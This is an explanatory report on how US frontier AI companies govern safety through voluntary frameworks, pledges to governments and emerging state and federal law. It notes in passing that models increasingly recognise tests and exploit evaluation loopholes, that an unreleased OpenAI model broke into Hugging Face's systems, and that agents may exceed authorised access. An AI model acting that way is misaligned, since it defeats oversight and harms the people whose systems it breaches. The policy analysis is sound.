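# Voluntary self-governance and binding regulation of frontier AI companies in the United States

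## Background: the companies, the kinds of commitment and the state of US law

The companies that build the most capable AI systems in the United States mostly set their own safety rules. They decide which dangers to test for, publish some of their policies on them, and make promises to governments. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of these systems, although some states had. People disagree about how much the companies' own rules achieve without legal enforcement, and whether a company should accept binding oversight before it has to.

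### The companies and the harms at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Five American companies come up throughout the debate. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, also train their own models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition of a frontier developer, and they usually base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, sometimes adding a revenue test. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July 2026, covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

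Three harms dominate the discussion. One is that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such a weapon. This does not prove that the models do help.

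Much of the evidence that AI is used in real cyberattacks comes from the companies themselves. Their security analyses indicate that malicious actors and groups associated with states already use AI tools in their operations.

The remaining harm can occur without an ill-intentioned user. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps, may go beyond what its operator authorised, for example by breaking into a computer system unrelated to the task. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would adopt controls against this and other dangers.

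Tests for these harms have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability until after release.

### Seven instruments, from internal policy to the power to block a model

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law does not require a company to make. A binding rule is a legal duty that the company cannot change and that carries a penalty for breach. Several arrangements fall between a company's private habits and a government order and combine elements of both. They are described below in order of how hard they are for the company to escape.

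The first kind of commitment is an internal policy, a rule that a company applies to itself and need not disclose. Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos, its most advanced model in June 2026, were an internal policy that happened to be public. An AP report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), attributed the tight limits to the company's fears about cybersecurity. Anthropic chose who got access and could extend it to others at its own discretion.

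A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its policy, but the company can still rewrite the policy.

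Companies can also make their commitments to a government. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord on 3 December. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December and aim to hold the first meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January 2027. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

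A code that companies can choose to sign is closer to law. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is optional, but the code spells out in practical terms duties that are mandatory under the EU's AI Act, so a company that refuses to sign must show in another way that it complies.

A disclosure law requires a company to give certain information to the public or an authority. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face civil penalties. They must also file incident reports, which notify an authority of serious failures in a model or its safeguards. This is close to what scholars of regulation call enforced self-regulation, because the company writes the framework and the law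 requires the company to follow it.

An audit law goes further, since the authority no longer has to take the company's word. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines whether a company's safeguards exist and work. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act and has been rewriting it. Her new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, the practice of having AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An auditor usually visits and leaves, while an embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. A company can admit an embedded evaluator with or without a law.

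The last power is to block a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer rather than try to sort customers by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials relied on general export powers because no statute gives them one designed for AI models.

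This order reflects only how firmly each instrument binds a company. A demanding internal policy may protect the public better than a weak statute. A statute needs a compliance regime, meaning duties and the reporting, checking and penalties that enforce them, because a duty that no official checks may constrain a company little more than a promise would.

### Supporting a law, volunteering for oversight and obeying

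People who say that an AI company accepts regulation may mean that it supports a proposed law, submits to oversight that no law requires, or obeys an existing law. Anthropic, for example, had done all three by mid-June 2026.

On 10 June, Anthropic called for greater federal oversight, including a power for the government to block models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. No such law existed, so the call placed no duty on Anthropic. If Congress had acted on it, the duty would have applied to Anthropic's rivals as well.

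Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed voluntary agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, access to their major new models for testing before and after release. A company that volunteers in this way takes on the burden immediately, whatever its competitors do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

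Two days after its call for oversight, Anthropic received the export directive and obeyed it under protest. It said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new model releases. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic thus supported a power to block models, complied when officials used such a power against it, and objected to how they used it, and these positions are consistent. A company can also lobby against a bill and then comply fully with the resulting law, or open its models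 to government testers while opposing any law that would make the testing compulsory.

AI companies are commonly suspected of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. For example, a large company might back a rule that it can afford to follow and its smaller competitors cannot. This concern applies mainly to supporting a law, because a company that supports a law often helps write it. It has little to do with obeying a law that somebody else wrote.

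### Federal policy from 2023 to December 2026

Presidents have made most federal policy on frontier AI by executive order. These orders instruct federal agencies, and the next president can cancel them. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, he required companies that trained the largest models to report on their training and share safety test results with the government.

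The duty lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda revoked by *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (text on GovInfo, the government's document service).

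In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. This was close to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

Sources differ on how much federal money the moratorium would have put at risk for states that regulate AI. Insurance Journal describes the Senate version as limited, saying it would only have kept those states from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, said the moratorium held $42 billion of broadband money hostage. Her figure comes from a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation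 Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which also counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The vote left state laws in place and created no federal rule to replace them.

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty different state regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. He gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list were to lose some of their federal broadband money. Trump also asked for a draft federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centres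 and the states' own use of AI.

None of this cancels a state law by itself, because the task force has to persuade a judge and Congress has to pass the draft. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts over the following year as the order, a White House legislative framework of March 2026 and a statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July, "none of them a statute". The Justice Department joined the litigation over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled.

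Federal policy towards the developers themselves stayed voluntary. In late May 2026 the White House called off the signing of an order on frontier models after an overnight campaign by Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and others (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump signed a similar text on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no authority for mandatory licences, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service pointed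 out that major developers might decline to take part. The directive against Anthropic followed ten days after the signing, but it was mandatory and relied on a different power.

As of early December 2026, the United States still had no federal statute on frontier AI safety. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, and Trahan was preparing the revised FRONTIER Act for the Congress that meets in January. Her outline replaces the bill's original limits on state law with floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not yet agreed to the changes.

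## Company safety frameworks: how they bind and how they are revised

Safety frameworks usually make if-then commitments. If a model has a certain ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will hold the model back if it cannot supply them in time. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, saw a political advantage in these commitments, because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen once it does.

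Karnofsky also hoped that companies would use the frameworks to try out tests and safeguards, and that legislators could then require those that proved practicable. Anthropic, which published the first framework in September 2023, wanted its approach to be "exportable". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the research blog of the policy institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed with similar frameworks, and say that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them. Karnofsky thinks legislators copied the requirement to have a framework but have not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

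### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four capability thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold for novel weapons is higher, because the model would have to replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains their successors.

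The remaining threshold concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic changed this definition three times in 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers three tracked areas of capability and uses thresholds called High and Critical. According to The Decoder, a risk qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. OpenAI relied on its definition of severe harm when it dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed out that OpenAI's earlier Critical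 level had described a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. He accepted that society also has to respond to that danger, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

Next the company has to test for the ability. Anthropic at first tested every three months. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Since February 2026 it has instead promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months. It now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

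Results are often ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating research. It added that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like.

An ambiguous result can still have consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company held back a significant number of research workloads until they could meet a stricter security standard. The Critical threshold seems to have slowed OpenAI's work to the company's disadvantage, although OpenAI set the security standard and judged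 when the workloads met it.

At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, special access for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and measures against theft of the model. For more advanced abilities, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends to the whole industry. For example, it recommends security at roughly Level 4 on a scale devised by the think tank RAND, which would protect a model against theft by a hostile state, but it does not promise to reach that level alone.

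A company's promise of safeguards means little unless it states how well they must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, praises the clearer structure and the attention to risks from models used inside the company. It objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report when Anthropic's case rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies'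 models already pose.

OpenAI bases its approval decisions on written reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily tell who does this work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the disbanding of the company's preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Anthropic also handles exceptions internally. It says that it will either follow the safeguards described in its latest report or disclose noteworthy departures, so disclosure can take the place of compliance. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the policy means when it is unclear. The same officer and the chief executive propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes, but it does not have to give advance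 notice or get anyone else's consent.

Anthropic does have some checks. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin in the policy. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and adopted the longer test interval. The disclosure was candid and the lapses look minor, but no outside party was involved in finding the breach, judging its seriousness or relaxing the rule Anthropic had broken.

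### How much the frameworks specify

Most other companies put less of this in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each score. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

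Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Each commitment in that hypothetical framework already exists at some company, which counts against the common defence that the field is too young for firmer commitments. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from older industries.

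| Area of risk management | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Some weaknesses recur across the industry. Most companies scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Plans for keeping control of a model that resists its operators mostly described future research. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

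These scores measure what companies write down, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also acknowledge that nuclear power practices are a demanding standard for such a new industry. Their finding about wording is harder to discount. Companies often say that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, and an outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own risk management than for outsiders trying to hold it to account.

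### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of larger models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Keeping this promise could be very expensive. The policy allowed looser restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

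Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before giving it up. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the policy and found that the October 2024 version replaced the general pause with a commitment to act promptly to reduce risk in the interim. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler measures if these gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision, in which the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

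The 2024 version also widened the exception. According to Williams and Freund, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Yet its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and one clause still provided for a pause in training until security was good enough. Williams and Freund say many people took the pause to be binding and Anthropic failed to correct them.

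Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed these promises. The company's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also worried that it had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

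Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It put three things in place of the pause:

- **Conditional delays.** If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of all competitors, it will delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. A model counts as highly capable only at the threshold for automated research.
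- **Risk Reports.** Anthropic publishes its overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a public list of goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress and says that the goals are "not hard commitments". It will try to avoid lowering a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

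Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and defends it largely from his experience inside the company. He says the old policy worked well when it set a hard target that staff could reach. It pushed many departments to cooperate on making Anthropic's models resist attempts to extract help with biological weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But the old policy also required protecting more advanced models against theft by a hostile state, and he saw no way to do that in the time available without stopping development, perhaps for years. He thought the prospect of such a stop was distorting the company's plans and its risk assessments. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, but he does not want Anthropic to commit to one beforehand because he expects that pausing under present political conditions would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

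This testimony is informed, but it comes from the person who led the rewrite, and outsiders cannot check what he says about the pressures on staff. Williams and Freund, who had no part in writing the policy, disliked the change at first and now have a mixed but more favourable view of it. A company in Anthropic's position could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its exception, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last option because a company that relied on the exception would have a reason to argue that its own contribution to risk was small even when it was not.

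They still think that version 3.0 makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and they don't expect the same reaction to a report that admits high risk while justifying a release. They also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. They argue that if competition prevents any company from acting alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. In the meantime, it could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models, without much weakening its competitive position.

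Karnofsky, who defends the revision, does not believe that any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like this. Williams and Freund, who criticize it, already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would. If they are right, Anthropic gave up a promise that it would probably have broken when it was most needed. Karnofsky's evidence suggests that the old policy did change what Anthropic did where compliance was demanding but manageable.

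Anthropic has since issued four more versions. The latest, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November. None restores the pause. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 slightly strengthened outside scrutiny by allowing the Trust to demand an external review of a Risk Report and requiring it to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to mark where it has removed material from a public report, but allows it to restrict the full text to about 200 employees. Previously, all staff with ordinary clearance could read it.

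### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI had made its safeguards depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it adjust them if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable protections, a clause OpenAI disclosed in its list of changes. The clause resembles Anthropic's former exception, because both companies set a high standard and reserved the right to lower it. Anthropic now sets a lower standard and promises to raise it if the company is clearly ahead or if its competitors are just as careful.

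OpenAI's clause allowing it to lower its safeguards depends on a rival's release, which is public, although outsiders may struggle to judge whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on evidence about what competitors are about to build or how well they can defend it, and Anthropic says that in many cases it will not have enough information. When nobody knows where competitors stand, Anthropic has no duty to delay, whereas OpenAI's ordinary safeguards stay in force. OpenAI's design is therefore stronger on this point, provided that the company does not lower its safeguards too readily.

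Google DeepMind took a similar step in 2025, when it allowed its release decisions to take into account a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, since each company's lapse gives others a reason to relax their own standards. The companies respond that a safeguard on one model protects few people if an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. That argument is persuasive when the two models really are equivalent, but the company that wants to release its model decides whether they are.

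OpenAI's clause may change, because the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The announcement followed the Astra finding and a breach in which another of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the framework dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. The company was also strengthening its monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

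### What changes from one version to the next

Zhu examined whether Anthropic's retreat from its pause promise was an isolated case. For the 12 companies with frameworks, Zhu collected every published version that could still be retrieved, along with whatever each company had said about its revisions. Seven companies had issued at least two versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, matching each commitment in the older text with its counterpart in the newer one.

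Zhu counted a change as material if it affected a commitment's scope or trigger, who had to act, how firmly they were bound, what the company would disclose, or what consequence would follow. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. Zhu classed a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect, even if it became stronger in another.

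By this method, 306 existing commitments changed materially. In 230 cases (75 percent), the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Companies strengthened the rest. (The study's breakdown by pair adds up to 307, but the difference is too small to affect the result.) Without Anthropic's revisions, the share is still 67 percent. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and it removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

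The companies also added 173 commitments, which Zhu counts separately. Commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated make up 48 percent of all changes when additions are included, so the study does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. The additions were concentrated in Meta's 2026 revision (57) and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (26). The 75 percent figure covers only existing commitments, which people may already have relied on. The study counts every change equally, but a new promise to publish reports does not necessarily make up for the loss of an old promise to pause.

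Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account would have learned of each change. Zhu could do this for only eight pairs, because xAI published no account of its four revisions. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, including additions. The companies did not mention 118 of them, or 30 percent, even in general terms. For another 134, they named the kind of commitment that had changed but did not make clear how it had changed. Zhu counts both groups as undisclosed, which gives the headline figure of 64 percent.

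By this broader measure, companies failed to disclose 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones. The gap nearly disappears, at 33 percent against 30 percent, when counting only changes that companies did not mention at all. This suggests that companies tended to be vague about what they had weakened more than they hid it. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

The coding is the main reason for caution. Zhu used Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, for the first round of classification and for the checks on it, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but much less well on whether the company had disclosed it. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that went entirely unmentioned fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the broader figure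 fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The finding that existing commitments mostly weakened is therefore better supported than any single figure for disclosure. Zhu also doesn't compare these rates with those in other industries, so it is unclear whether they are unusual.

A simple way to make revisions visible is to publish a redline, a copy of the new text with every alteration marked. Anthropic has done this for five of its revisions. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unclear or unmentioned. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. It explained at length why it was giving up the pause but did not mention that it was also dropping a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu proposes that the law require companies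 to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Companies could still weaken their frameworks under such a rule, but an auditor would know which promises had applied before.

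## Pledges to governments and how far they were kept

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but it cannot alone amend a pledge to a government that its competitors have also signed. Three pledges bear most directly on frontier models. Companies made the first to the Biden White House in July 2023, the second at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the third to the Trump White House on 29 September 2026. The best evidence on compliance concerns the first.

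| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Seven companies in July 2023, eight more in September, Apple in July 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| What they promised | Eight commitments on testing, security and openness | To assess risks, set thresholds and stop if they cannot make a model safe | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
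| How precise the wording is | Mixed: some clauses only name a goal | Clear about the steps, but each company sets its own thresholds | Clear about who does the checking, silent on the standard they apply |
| Who monitors | Nobody | No designated outside body | The company's own auditor and directors, with a federal task force following progress |
| What follows a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

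A company that breaks one of these pledges risks damage to its reputation and possibly a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat some broken public promises as deception.

### What each text promises

The signatories of the three-page 2023 document promised to red-team their models, which means trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to let outsiders do the same. They agreed to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to identify AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail. The last two commitments were to study the risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

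Outsiders can check some of these promises fairly easily, such as the promise to pay people who report flaws. They can't check others, such as the clause in which companies "commit generally" to a list of goals that includes "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", because nobody could say when a company has done enough of either.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

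The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments focus more narrowly on dangerous models. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, the signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training, to set thresholds for those risks, and to stop work on any model they could not build or deploy safely. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This is the most demanding of the three pledges, because neither White House text obliges a company to hold back a model, but it is weakened by letting each company set its own thresholds.

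The 2026 accord says little about particular tests or safeguards and a good deal about who should check them. It sets out four layers, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording:

1. Each company runs internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are to ensure that "its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
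2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

Only the clause about hacking describes a result the public might be able to observe. If a model breaks into somebody's computers, the controls did not do what the company said they would, though the company could still answer that it had promised robust controls and had them. Everything else in the four layers concerns the company's internal organisation, and nothing in them corresponds to the 2023 promises to report publicly on models and share information with governments.

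According to the National Law Review, the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use, or what the board committee must do about a serious finding. It also doesn't require a company to publish the audit. No agency supervises compliance, and the government neither selects nor approves the auditors. The article describes these omissions as excusable in such a short agreement, but also as the accord's main weakness.

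Press accounts have overstated what the accord says. Sanger (2026) wrote that the companies had agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. The published text provides only for "independent assessments" by an auditor or evaluator, who could do this on occasional visits.

Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and executives from Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. All three companies had signed the 2023 commitments. xAI, which had not signed those commitments, signed the accord.

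### What the 2023 signatories could show

Wang and colleagues assessed whether all 16 signatories had kept the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the document's own words for each. The three indicators for the commitment on model weights, for example, were whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. A company got one point for each indicator it met, with no partial credit.

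Wang and colleagues scored companies using only material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. The two agreed on 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. A company and its critics will probably disagree more often than two careful researchers reading the same documents.

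The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Amazon and Meta both scored 67 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

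A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models, and they might have done the same work and published as much about it without any promise to the White House.

Companies scored lowest on security for model weights. Eleven, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero, and no company met all three indicators. The study gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. The higher figure cannot be right, because only five of the 16 companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7 percent, so the average can be at most about 21 percent.

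Rewards for reporting flaws came next, with an average score of 34 percent and eight companies scoring zero. Scores on some individual promises were even lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the federal AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

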